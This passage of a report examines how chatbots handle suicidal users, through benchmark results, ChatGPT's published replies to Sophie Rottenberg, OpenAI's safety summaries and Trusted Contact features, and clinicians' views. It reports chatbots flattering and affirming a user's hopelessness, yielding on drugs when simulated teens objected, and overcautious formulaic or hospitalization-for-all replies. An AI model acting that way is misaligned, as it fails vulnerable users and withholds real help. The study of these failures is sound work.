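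With GPT-5.5, 23.3% of conversations had five or more flags when the user had only suicidal thoughts, compared with 10.0% when the user had an explicit plan. With Grok 4.3, the share was higher when the user had a plan, rising from 65.0% to 100%. Grok 4.3 recognized the crisis in 85% of conversations overall, so a model can detect danger and still reply unsafely.

The main weakness of this test is the grading. Six experts approved the definitions in the rubric, but they did not grade the conversations. The judge also came from the same company as GPT-5.5, which Bentley and colleagues advise against, though it did not obviously favor GPT-5.5, since Claude scored better. The red flags are also broader than Transluce's category of encouraging suicide. This probably explains why Transluce found almost no such cases among newer models, while this test found flags in nearly half the conversations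 with the two safest products.

Smaller tests suggest that chatbots still have difficulty with indirect signs of risk. In May 2026 the Seattle company Mpathic reported that six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). *SAFE-Teen* (2026), published in November, used simulated teenagers. Instructions that told the chatbot it was talking to a teenager cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but it still failed to respond to indirect suicide risk 52% of the time. It also became more likely to give way on diagnosis, medication or drugs when the simulated teenagers objected to a limit it had set.

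Findings on referral are less consistent. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 2026) reported that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently did not refer users to help. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) describes what is probably the same research, a test by the company Scale AI called DistressBench. The 35% is a share of conversations, not of chatbots. Liao and colleagues found a higher referral rate for general-purpose chatbots, 82.9%, but a rate of only 5.4% for companion apps. The two tests may well have counted different things as a referral.

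All of these tests are already slightly out of date because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The newest models Transluce tested date from July, and Liao and colleagues finished collecting conversations that month.

### Why safe replies can make an unsafe conversation

A grader can spot some faults in a single reply, such as a dangerous detail or a cruel remark, but has to read the whole conversation to confirm an omission. For example, if a rubric requires the chatbot to ask about a suicide plan at some point after the user mentions suicide, no single reply can break that rule, because the chatbot might still ask in the next one. Belli and colleagues make the related point that a reply that is acceptable once may become harmful if the chatbot keeps repeating it while the danger goes unaddressed.

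ChatGPT's published replies to Rottenberg show the difference. The scores below are only an illustration. No clinician assigned them, and they are based only on the passages her mother and reporters have published.

A typical rubric for single replies covers empathy, referral and the absence of harmful detail. In early November, Rottenberg told ChatGPT that she planned to end her life after Thanksgiving. Its reply meets the criteria for empathy and the absence of harmful detail. It also meets the referral criterion if urging her to contact another person is enough, but a strict grader would want a crisis line, and the version in The New York Times doesn't include one.

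The table also includes Sophie Rottenberg's first published message about suicidal thoughts, to which ChatGPT replied with six steps. It then groups the published exchanges from the fall.

| Criterion | Six-step reply | November reply | Exchanges taken together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows empathy | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Refers her to other people | Pass | Pass, if leniently graded | Pass |
| Gives no harmful detail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
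| Asks about plan, intent and means | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Follows up on earlier advice | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Fail |
| Responds to change over weeks | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored | Fail |

The published replies raise no concerns on the first three criteria but look much worse on the last three. None includes a question about whether she had made the safety plan that ChatGPT recommended, or how things were going with her therapist. By November she had a date in mind, yet the reply as published, though more urgent, offered less practical help than the six steps.

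A short reply could have passed the fourth criterion. It could have asked whether Rottenberg was safe at that moment and whether she had chosen a suicide method, given her the crisis line, and asked which family member she could tell that day. To pass the last two criteria, ChatGPT would have had to ask again later, and certainly before Thanksgiving.

The unpublished pages could change some of these scores.

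None of the tests above would have scored the last criterion properly. VERA-MH grades each conversation independently and stops at 30 turns, and Liao and colleagues stopped at 20. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations of at most ten turns with nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Concerning behavior tended to increase even over those few turns.

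They propose a mechanism that fits Reiley's complaint that Harry affirmed her daughter's negative thoughts. A depressed user expresses hopelessness, the chatbot treats withdrawing from people as understandable, and the user feels understood and withdraws further, even though each reply seems kind. The conversations covered several psychiatric conditions, not only suicide risk, and all nine models are now old, but the case for testing longer conversations does not depend on the model.

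### The cost of too much caution

A chatbot can also fail by being too careful. If it answers every mention of despair with the same hotline number, a user may stop mentioning despair or move to a product with fewer safeguards. Developers have an incentive to be too careful because an unnecessary hotline number is unlikely to attract news coverage.

Decent evidence suggests that chatbots have been overcautious. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes a study in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini assessed cases of suicidal veterans. Compared with mental health professionals, the chatbots overrated the risk in the least acute cases and underrated it in the most acute. GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran. Such advice doesn't help anyone decide who needs a hospital, and it may discourage people who already fear being sent to one from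 speaking up.

*Between Help and Harm* (2025), a test of replies to mental health crises, found that models relied on formulaic and inauthentic default replies and often misread the user's context. In the study by Bentley and colleagues, the clinicians' most common rating was "suboptimal but low potential for harm," at 33.6%. That category includes, among other faults, needless or repeated safety questions, robotic language and more resources than a person could take in.

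It is much less certain that such replies drive people away. Many of VERA-MH's simulated users ended the conversation in apparent frustration, but they were language models told to leave when the chatbot stopped being useful. The surveys of real people by Ajmani and colleagues and by Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that referrals often do little good, but don't show that they do harm. An AI company could investigate this by comparing how often users stop writing, or stop mentioning suicide, after a reply that only gives a hotline number and after one that also asks a question.

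The choice of rubric can make the problem worse. Liao and colleagues score a conversation without red flags as green, so a chatbot that pasted a hotline number into all 20 replies might get a perfect result. They acknowledge that green does not necessarily mean adequate support. Weilnhammer and colleagues found trade-offs between different kinds of risk and warn that reducing one harm can increase another.

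Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, doubts that even the right suggestion is enough. She told NPR that people who intend to die "need to be connected to a human who's trained in suicide risk assessment."

VERA-MH's standard for best practice is meant to avoid both errors. The chatbot should ask a clear question at a sign of risk but not keep repeating it, offer a few specific resources, and address whatever stops the user from seeking help. For Rottenberg, that last step would have meant asking why she could not tell her therapist.

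## ChatGPT begins to carry warnings between chats and to alert a chosen person, May 2026

OpenAI added two features to ChatGPT in May 2026 that relate to Reiley's complaint that nobody learned what her daughter had told Harry. On May 7 it began offering Trusted Contact, which can alert a person the user has chosen. On May 14 it described safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to later ones. The company had said in August 2025 that it was exploring both ideas.

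### Safety summaries

A request that looks harmless in a new chat can be alarming given what the same person wrote a week earlier. Someone who wants help wording a loving letter to their parents is probably in no danger, unless they recently named a date for their death. The model cannot distinguish the two cases if nothing from the earlier chat carries over to the new one.

According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses a note in a later chat only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. It may then try to calm the situation, refuse to give details, or suggest something safer. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it does not use them as long-term memory or to personalize replies.

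OpenAI keeps the notes for "a limited time" but does not say how long. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much of the earlier conversation to cover, and how long ChatGPT should consider it. Someone can be suicidal for months, so a note that expires quickly may be gone when it is needed. But a record of a suicidal crisis is extremely sensitive personal data, and the announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct it.

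OpenAI reports that, in difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% within long single conversations. Across separate conversations, they improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The 39% figure is the better guide to how much the summaries help, because a model can notice warning signs within one chat without a summary.

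OpenAI gives no starting rate for either figure. If the percentages are relative, a 50% gain could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, or from 64% to 96%. The improved rates cannot exceed 100%, so on this reading ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of the long test conversations and at least 28% of the linked ones. If OpenAI meant percentage points, those minimum failure rates would be higher, and if it meant a fall in failures, the starting rates could have been anything. OpenAI chose hard cases for the tests, so none of these figures describe ordinary use.

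OpenAI also scored the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that most notes contain a trivial slip, or that 83.5% are perfect and 16.5% are badly wrong. A badly wrong note could follow a user into later chats, for example by recording a friend's suicidal thoughts as the user's own. In everyday conversations, testers had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

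### How Trusted Contact works

To set up Trusted Contact, an adult with a personal ChatGPT account enters the name and email address of one other adult in the settings, and preferably a phone number. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* advises talking to that person first and suggests ways to raise the subject. ChatGPT then sends the contact an invitation, which they have a week to accept. The feature stays inactive until someone accepts, and the user can choose someone else if the contact declines or does not answer.

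After that, automated systems watch for conversations in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger. If they detect one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to contact that person directly, and suggests a few opening lines. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company tries to finish these reviews in under an hour.

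If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, OpenAI sends the contact a brief message to tell them that suicide came up in a worrying way and to ask them to check in with the user. The message contains no excerpts from the chat. The contact does not need a ChatGPT account, and OpenAI now lists WhatsApp among the ways it can reach them.

OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that no reviewer will read a conversation under this feature, and no contact will hear about it, unless the user has been warned first. This is fair to the user, and it may prompt some people to call the contact before OpenAI does. It also gives someone who wants to stay hidden a chance to stop writing. Users can remove a contact at any time, but ChatGPT then tells the contact, which might make an attentive friend ask why.

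OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises the person who gets the alert to ask plainly about suicide, to listen before trying to solve anything, and to arrange another conversation before ending the first. If they cannot reach the user, they should try another route or another person, and they should call emergency services if the danger may be immediate. OpenAI tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe, and that they should not talk about how much the user's death would hurt everyone. The latter is good advice when the user is someone like Rottenberg, who was already preoccupied with what her death would do to her family.

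OpenAI stresses that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. Even if reviewers meet the one-hour target, the contact may be asleep or at work when the message arrives.

### Who signs up

OpenAI has not published how many people use Trusted Contact. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company had seen "good adoption" but did not say how many people had enrolled or how often the feature was used. When an NPR radio host asked whether the feature was helping people at risk, Chatterjee answered, "We don't know yet."

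Many users have probably never heard of the feature. Chatterjee reported in NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 14, 2026) that she, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it. A colleague who had never used ChatGPT opened an account on her phone, and nothing in the setup mentioned the feature. When she asked about it aloud, ChatGPT's voice mode at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. Raila said that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts.

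Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally all users would be offered the feature before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs the suicide prevention nonprofit Now Matters Now, tried the enrollment steps and found them simple, but thought someone very upset might find them harder to follow.

Whiteside also has the best evidence that people want to choose a contact. Earlier in 2026 her organization held focus groups with members of its peer support groups, who live with suicidal thoughts or have survived attempts. The participants, some of whom use chatbots, wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But they had already told others about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expects more reluctance from people who have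 never told anyone, because people seriously considering suicide often believe that they are a burden and that others would be better off without them. A trained clinician can work through that belief with a patient while they decide together whom to name, but Lockman doubts that a chatbot can.

Wilcox had described other weaknesses to NPR in August. A user can open a second account without naming a contact. If the chosen person ignores or declines the invitation, the user may feel rejected at a bad time. She called the feature a small step in the right direction that leaves the responsibility with the user.

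### What the features might have changed for Rottenberg

Rottenberg died 15 months before either feature existed. Nobody can know how she would have responded to them, but the published parts of the log include moments when each might have applied.

Safety summaries are meant to record statements like her early November message about ending her life after Thanksgiving. With such a summary, ChatGPT could have asked about the date in a later chat, even one about recipes or cover letters. But OpenAI's rule that a summary must be relevant to a serious safety concern might have kept it out of those chats. It might also have kept it out of the chat where she requested a list of daily habits, which looked healthy and later reassured her parents.

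A summary would have been most clearly useful when Rottenberg asked for a suicide note. If she pasted her own draft into a new chat and asked ChatGPT to make it gentler, a summary might have linked the letter to her earlier disclosures. But NPR reports that ChatGPT had already refused twice. If all three requests came in one chat, that chat already contained the warning signs, and a summary would have added little. About three months also passed between the November message and her death, so a summary kept for 30 days would have expired unless she wrote something in the meantime that led to a new one.

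A summary could also have changed only ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT could have alerted someone else only if Rottenberg had chosen a trusted contact. She had written that she had told nobody about her suicidal thoughts and did not plan to, and she had instructed Harry to keep what she said confidential. If ChatGPT had suggested the feature to her that November, she would very likely have declined.

She might have answered differently in the spring of 2024, when she was well and asking ChatGPT about smoothies and training for Kilimanjaro. Someone setting up an account in good health could name a best friend as routinely as on a form at the doctor's office. If she had named hers, and if the detector had flagged the November message and the reviewers had judged it serious, her friend would have heard at least five weeks before her parents learned anything on December 14.

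An alert in January might have mattered more, because by then her parents believed the crisis was over. A message that suicide had come up again would have contradicted the impression of recovery given by the acting class, the soup kitchen and the list of habits. She could still have removed the contact, used another account, or told her friend it was a misunderstanding, much as she told her parents in December not to worry.

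### How many alerts would be wrong

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. The share of flags that are right also depends on how common the risk is:

share of flags that are right = s·p / ( s·p + (1 − c)·(1 − p) )

where *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *p* is the proportion of users at risk.

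NPR applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week to 900 million weekly users, and got 1.35 million people. Assume that a detector checks every user once a week and catches 90% of those 1.35 million. (The accuracy figures here and in the table are assumptions.)

| Specificity | People flagged correctly each week | People flagged wrongly each week | Share of flags that are right |
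|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.2 million | 9.0 million | 12% |
| 99.9% | 1.2 million | 0.9 million | 57% |
| 99.985% | 1.2 million | 0.135 million | 90% |

In every row the detector also misses 135,000 people at risk. OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, which raises all the counts but does not change the percentages.

With a specificity of 99%, the feature would wrongly flag one ordinary user in 100 every week. If the errors were random, about 41% of ordinary users would get at least one false flag in a year. At 99.9%, 5% would. Real errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as novelists, nurses and the bereaved. That would spare most users but make the feature nearly useless for the people it kept flagging.

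The calculation also treats a week as a single test, but someone who has 20 conversations a week is tested 20 times. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will flag about 2% of such users each week. A detector advertised as 99.9% accurate per conversation could therefore do worse per person than the first row of the table.

If human reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones, the share of alerts that are right would rise from 12% to 55% in the first row and from 57% to 92% in the second. The share of people at risk who trigger an alert would fall from 90% to 81%. Reviewers may do worse, because they read the same words that misled the software and cannot question the user. Even clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI disagreed about a quarter of the time.

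At ten minutes a case, reviewing 10.2 million flags a week would take about 42,500 full-time reviewers, or 8,800 at 99.9% specificity. OpenAI says it has a small team, which is possible because it reviews conversations for this purpose only when the user has enrolled a contact. If 1% of users had done so, 88 reviewers could handle the flags at 99.9% specificity, though covering nights and meeting a one-hour target would take more.

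Enrollment may also make the alerts more accurate. If the people who sign up are mostly those with a history of suicidal thoughts, like the members of Whiteside's groups, their risk is far higher than 0.15%. If 5% of enrolled users were at risk in a given week, 83% of the alerts from the detector in the first row would be correct, before any human review. Wilcox's suggestion to offer the feature to everybody is probably the only way to reach someone who will later hide a crisis, but it would enroll many people at low risk and so raise the proportion of false alarms. OpenAI would then need a more specific detector, or many more reviewers, to keep the alerts believable.

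Alerts that nobody opted into would be much less accurate, because they would cover the whole population. They would also go to people who had never agreed to receive them or discussed what to do. At 99% specificity, without review, about seven of every eight alerts would be wrong, and relatives would soon learn to ignore them. Even a correct alert would mean only that someone's messages showed signs of planning or intent, and most such people will not die by suicide.

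### Parental alerts at OpenAI and its rivals

OpenAI introduced alerts about teenagers before alerts about adults. In September 2025, it added parental controls that can notify parents in a few high-risk situations if they have linked their account to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, published on August 18, 2026, announced a version of ChatGPT that turns on when users say they are 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI also added parental notices about eating disorders.

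Seven weeks later, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, published an independent test. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that researchers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account, and received no alerts. Geoffrey Fowler, who works at the institute, adds in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (2026) that some of these conversations lasted an hour. The researchers did receive four alerts in their wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects.

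The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI disputes the test. The company said that alerts can take several hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests may have ended before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Reuters story. Such a delay would also explain why only the older accounts produced alerts. Common Sense replied that some of its accounts had been linked long enough, and Fowler also reports failures well after the first few hours.

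If the alerts were active on 12 accounts and every one deserved an alert, a detector that caught more than about 22% of such cases would have had less than a 5% chance of sending none. This is only a rough guide because it is unclear how many accounts had been linked for long enough, but assuming 90% sensitivity may be far too generous for a first disclosure. OpenAI says that Trusted Contact builds on the parental alerts, though the detectors may differ. Caution about false alarms would produce this pattern, because a system that requires evidence to build up over weeks raises fewer false alarms but misses a person who discloses a crisis once.

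The same tests showed mixed changes in ChatGPT's own advice. After the teen version arrived, ChatGPT more often encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult. But for prompts that clinicians thought warranted a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a specific kind of professional fell from 68% to 58%. The institute gets some of its funding from technology companies, including makers of products it reviews, and says it has full editorial independence.

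In July 2026 Meta said that, like OpenAI, it would alert parents if a teenager discussed suicide or self-harm with its chatbot, Meta AI (Constantin, 2026, *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI*). *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide* (ABC News, 2026) adds that the tools include emergency response features. Google's Gemini filters what it tells children, but as of November 6 it had no way to report a chat to parents. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported that day that Google appeared to be building one. All of these alerts concern minors, so none would have applied to a 29-year-old.

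### Whether a chatbot should tell anyone

The privacy argument against alerts is that people may write less if ChatGPT might tell someone, or move to a product whose maker promises never to. Many people confide in chatbots because they do not want to worry anyone, and some because they fear what a professional might do with the information. Some also have good reason to keep a crisis from the people closest to them, such as a violent partner or a parent who would throw them out. Even an alert with no excerpts from the chat reveals that the user may be in crisis.

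Autonomy is another argument against reporting people without their agreement. An adult who talks about wanting to die may still be capable of deciding who should know, and most people with suicidal thoughts never attempt suicide. Reporting them takes that decision away from a very large number of people to reach a much smaller number in immediate danger.

Therapists may also break confidentiality when the danger is serious, and people still see them, but many patients hide suicidal thoughts for this reason. The comparison therefore supports the worry about privacy as well as the case for alerts. Consent in advance is a better argument for alerts. Someone who is well can decide what should happen if they later become suicidal, and an alert then carries out their own earlier wish. Arthur Evans, chief executive of the American Psychological Association, made this point in OpenAI's announcement,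 saying that naming a person beforehand can make it easier to reach out while preserving the user's choice. His organization worked with OpenAI on the feature, so he is not a neutral judge, but Whiteside's focus groups asked for much the same thing.

Consent does not settle the harder case of someone who never enrolled. There the question is partly empirical. Imagine 1,000 suicidal users and a system of compulsory alerts. Suppose that 200 of them stop confiding in the chatbot because of it, that the system sends alerts about 81% of the remaining 800, and that one alert in 20 makes a lasting difference. About 32 people would be better off. The policy would do more harm than good if confiding in the chatbot had been making a comparable difference to more than 32 of the 200 who left, or 16%. (These numbers are invented too.)

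So the case for compulsory alerts depends on whether confiding in a chatbot protects people or keeps them from turning to one another, and existing studies have not settled this. With so many false alarms likely, that uncertainty is a strong reason not to alert relatives without consent. Still, the feature need not stay hidden in the settings. OpenAI could ask every adult once, when they open an account, either to name a contact or to decline.

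### A counselor, a safety plan or the police

| Measure | Who learns of the danger | Cost of a false alarm | How a user could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Contact | A person the user chose | A frightened friend or relative | Never enrolling, or using another account |
| Counselor joins the chat | A trained stranger | Some of the counselor's time | Closing the chat or denying the danger |
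| Compulsory safety plan | Nobody, unless the user tells someone | An interrupted conversation | Filling it in carelessly, or changing chatbots |
| Call to the police | Police, and perhaps a hospital | An unneeded and possibly frightening visit | Using a service that does not make such calls |

Calling the police is the most drastic of these. As of August 2025, OpenAI was not doing this for self-harm cases. Its help pages for Trusted Contact say it may share information related to the feature with authorities when necessary for safety, but they do not describe sending police to suicidal users. The contact decides whether to call emergency services. That seems sensible, since a friend can first check whether the alert is right and usually knows where the person is. But it delays any call, and if the contact does not answer, there may be no call at all.

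If a chatbot were known to call the police, its users would probably fear forced hospitalization as much as many therapy patients already do. At 12% accuracy, most of the police visits would be mistakes. Police should be called, if at all, only in the rare conversation where a reviewer sees that someone is currently harming themselves and no one else can be reached.

Reiley's idea of withholding further advice until the user completes a safety plan is far gentler. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of the user's time, and nothing private leaves the chat. But a user can complete the plan without meaning it. Rottenberg gave her parents a convincing list of healthy habits that ChatGPT had generated, and she could have had it write a safety plan too. Someone in acute distress might also take the refusal as another rejection and leave. A better version might have ChatGPT keep talking to the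 user while returning to the plan one question at a time. The plan already asks for the names of people who could help, so that question would be a natural point to offer Trusted Contact.

Wilcox would prefer that AI companies work with existing crisis services, so that a trained 988 counselor can join the conversation when a user starts talking about suicide. This could help someone like Rottenberg, who was hiding her thoughts from people she loved and did not want to hurt, because the counselor would be a stranger. She also would not have had to make a call, which may be where many referrals fail. A counselor could have asked her about plan, intent and means, which ChatGPT's published replies do not do, and could have judged her answers.

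The obstacle is again the number of flags. The 988 line serves only the United States. If a fifth of ChatGPT's flagged users were American and each conversation took 20 minutes, the detector with 99% specificity would require about 17,000 full-time counselors, and the one with 99.9% about 3,500. ChatGPT could reduce the load by first asking the user directly about suicide, then offering a counselor, who would join only if the user agreed. Some people would refuse, including some in the greatest danger. But the offer would reach users who had never opened the settings page while they were writing about wanting to die, and they could accept it with one tap.

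## Clinicians read the log, July and August 2026

The psychologist Ursula Whiteside is the only outside clinician who has commented publicly after reading the log. Chatterjee shared it with her for a report that NPR broadcast on July 27, 2026. A voice actor read Harry's lines in the broadcast, and a longer written version followed. Vaile Wright and Holly Wilcox also spoke to NPR, but about chatbots in general.

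Whiteside was suicidal as a young adult, so she knew that state of mind from her own experience as well as her clinical work. She also knew that Rottenberg had died by suicide, which makes missed chances to help easier to see. NPR did not report how much of the log Whiteside read.

### What Whiteside found

Whiteside's main criticism was that ChatGPT responded to what Rottenberg requested and not necessarily to her state of mind. For example, in the first published message about suicide, Rottenberg wrote that suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her healing and asked what she should do, as if the thoughts were an obstacle to self-improvement. ChatGPT accepted that framing and gave her six things to do. Whiteside told NPR that with a patient she knew to be suicidal, "we would talk about the suicidal thoughts first."

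Whiteside also criticized the response to Rottenberg's statement that she had told nobody about these thoughts and did not plan to. She said the statement "really warranted an exploration of why." The right response depends on the reason. Someone afraid of being hospitalized may need to hear that suicidal thoughts alone seldom lead to that, while someone worried about hurting her parents may need help working out what to tell them and how.

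Like Reiley, Whiteside saw shame in Rottenberg's log. She said that ChatGPT neither recognized nor questioned it. ChatGPT did tell Rottenberg that suicidal thoughts did not define her capacity to heal, which responds to shame in a way, but it could have sent that sentence to anyone. Whiteside would have told her that many people have been in the same situation and found someone to confide in when that had seemed impossible. Whiteside thought ChatGPT should also have helped Rottenberg find a way to tell her therapist or parents.

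In another reply that NPR printed, ChatGPT told Rottenberg that opening up was "deeply courageous" and showed she truly wanted a way out of her pain. She probably did, since she had written that she wanted to get better. But the wish to live can change from one day to the next, and a clinician would have asked about it.

Wright, who blames the business model for such flattery, told NPR that companies also exploit the need for validation by making chatbots seem as human as possible. OpenAI denies that it aims to hold people's attention. The log's repeated praise and closing offers of more support fit Wright's account. But a six-step list that covers everything at once is a poor way to prolong a conversation, and Whiteside's questions would have kept Rottenberg writing for longer. Developers also train chatbots to give complete answers, and that alone could explain what Whiteside noticed.

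Raila, OpenAI's spokesperson, called the case heartbreaking and told NPR that ChatGPT is now trained to recognize indirect cues and "warning signs that emerge over time." NPR quotes no reply from the company to Whiteside's specific criticisms.

### What a therapist does with the same disclosures

Reiley objects to ChatGPT calling itself a therapist and then leaving out much of what a therapist would do. She told NPR that any competent therapist would have assessed her daughter's risk and challenged her self-destructive thoughts by asking Sophie what she had done to deserve "such a harsh sentence."

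Reiley and Whiteside recommend slightly different things. Reiley wants the therapist to dispute a belief, whereas Whiteside wants to know first when the thought came and what preceded it. Therapists do both, but the order matters because an ashamed patient may hear an early challenge as one more person telling her she is wrong, and may stop talking.

A therapist who received Rottenberg's early November message about ending her life after Thanksgiving would begin with a risk assessment, which is missing from ChatGPT's published replies. The therapist would also ask how strong her suicidal thoughts were that day and why she had chosen that time.

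The next step is to find the triggers. Whiteside would ask when the thought first came that morning and "What happened right before that?" The answers might show that the thoughts follow a sleepless night or a rejected job application, which would give patient and therapist something specific to work on. ChatGPT included triggers in its six steps, but it told Rottenberg to reflect on her own about the situations, places or thoughts that made her feelings worse, and did not ask her to name one.

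They would then write a safety plan together. For such a plan, ChatGPT suggested coping strategies that included cold plunges, which Rottenberg had wanted in her morning routine that fall, so it may have tailored the list to her. A therapist would also ask whether she could do each item at two in the morning, and what she would try if it failed.

The therapist would also try to involve someone else, usually with the patient's agreement. She might invite a parent to the next session, or sit with the patient while the patient calls someone. ChatGPT urged Rottenberg to reach out to someone immediately, but left her to decide whom to contact and what to say.

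The last step is follow-up. With a date three weeks away, a therapist would probably see her again within days, phone between sessions, and make sure she was not alone when the date came. ChatGPT could not do this because in 2024 it replied only when she wrote.

The written content of ChatGPT's advice was better than this comparison may suggest. According to The Hospitalist's *Supporting Suicidal Patients After Discharge from the Emergency Department*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends that patients with suicidal ideation who leave an emergency department receive at least a referral to treatment, crisis line numbers, a safety plan made with them, and advice on restricting access to means of suicide. ChatGPT mentioned all four at one time or another, but it did not work with Rottenberg to make a safety plan.

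### Whether these steps prevent suicide

The best-known study of safety planning with follow-up calls, by Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018), compared 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for American veterans. At five of the hospitals, staff wrote a safety plan with each patient, then phoned to check on their risk and review the plan. Within six months, 3.0% of these patients had engaged in suicidal behavior, compared with 5.3% at the four hospitals that gave usual care, a difference of about one patient in 44. The patients who received the plan and calls also had about twice the odds of attending an outpatient mental health appointment. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so other differences between the hospitals may explain part of the result.

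*Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (2021) pooled the controlled studies then available and found 43% less suicidal behavior among people who had made such a plan. One person avoided suicidal behavior for every 16 who made a plan, which implies that the rate fell from roughly 14.5% to 8.3%. Suicidal thoughts did not decrease significantly. Allan House, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at the University of Leeds, called the review's conclusion "too sanguine" in a letter to the journal (House, 2022).

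Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025) have since reported a randomized trial in *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*. They recruited 800 people in two American jails who had recently attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with some intent. Everyone received improved standard care. Half also had one safety planning session in jail, and the same clinician was to phone them four to eight times in the six months after release. Among the 655 people who were released, those with safety plans had 42% fewer suicide events (attempts, preparations, suicide-related hospital stays and deaths) over a year, and 55% fewer attempts.

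About the same share of people had at least one suicide event with a safety plan (54.7%) as without one (53.4%). The clearest difference was among people with ten or more events, who made up 3.5% of the group with a plan and 8.6% of the group without. The plan and calls seem to have worked mainly by reducing repeated crises in the people who had the most of them. That is valuable, but it is limited evidence about how they would help someone like Rottenberg, who had no history of mental illness, because 89% of the trial's participants had attempted suicide before.

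Two reviews published in March 2026 reached different conclusions about brief help after a suicide attempt, such as safety plans, short courses of therapy, calls and postcards. *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) found 28% lower odds of another attempt across 23 trials. If 15% of people would otherwise have attempted suicide again (an invented figure), about 11% would with this help. *Acute-Phase Interventions After Self-Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence* (Roncete, Farhat and colleagues, 2026) found no kind of treatment that significantly reduced repeated self-harm. It also counted self-harm without suicidal intent, and it analyzed each type of treatment and each follow-up period separately, which leaves fewer trials in each comparison.

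Roncete and colleagues did find that people who received brief contact had 66% lower odds of dying by suicide more than a year later. That would be a very large benefit from phone calls and letters, but the estimate comes from at most seven trials of a rare outcome, and the confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 85%.

These studies make a reasonable case for safety planning in adults, especially with follow-up. The evidence is weaker for teenagers, since *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies and found no benefit. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the plan rather than the follow-up calls. *Suicide prevention in primary health care among socially vulnerable populations*, a July 2026 review, concludes that plans appear to work better when combined with other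 care, such as follow-up calls and coordinated referrals. Harry's advice came without a clinician or follow-up calls, so none of these results can be credited to it.

### How well clinicians predict suicide

Even with a full risk assessment, a therapist could not have reliably judged how likely Rottenberg was to attempt suicide. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017) combined 365 studies from five decades and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved in that time.

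In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (2022), Nock, Millner and colleagues asked clinicians treating 1,818 psychiatric patients at a Boston emergency department to estimate each patient's chance of attempting suicide within one month and within six months. The patients also spent about 25 minutes answering a questionnaire on a tablet. The researchers then measured how often each method gave a higher score to a patient who later attempted suicide than to one who did not. Guessing would do this 50% of the time.

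| Basis for the prediction | Within one month | Within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's judgment | 67% | 60% |
| Health records | 71% | 65% |
| Patient's own answers | 76% | 77% |
| All three combined | 78% | 78% |

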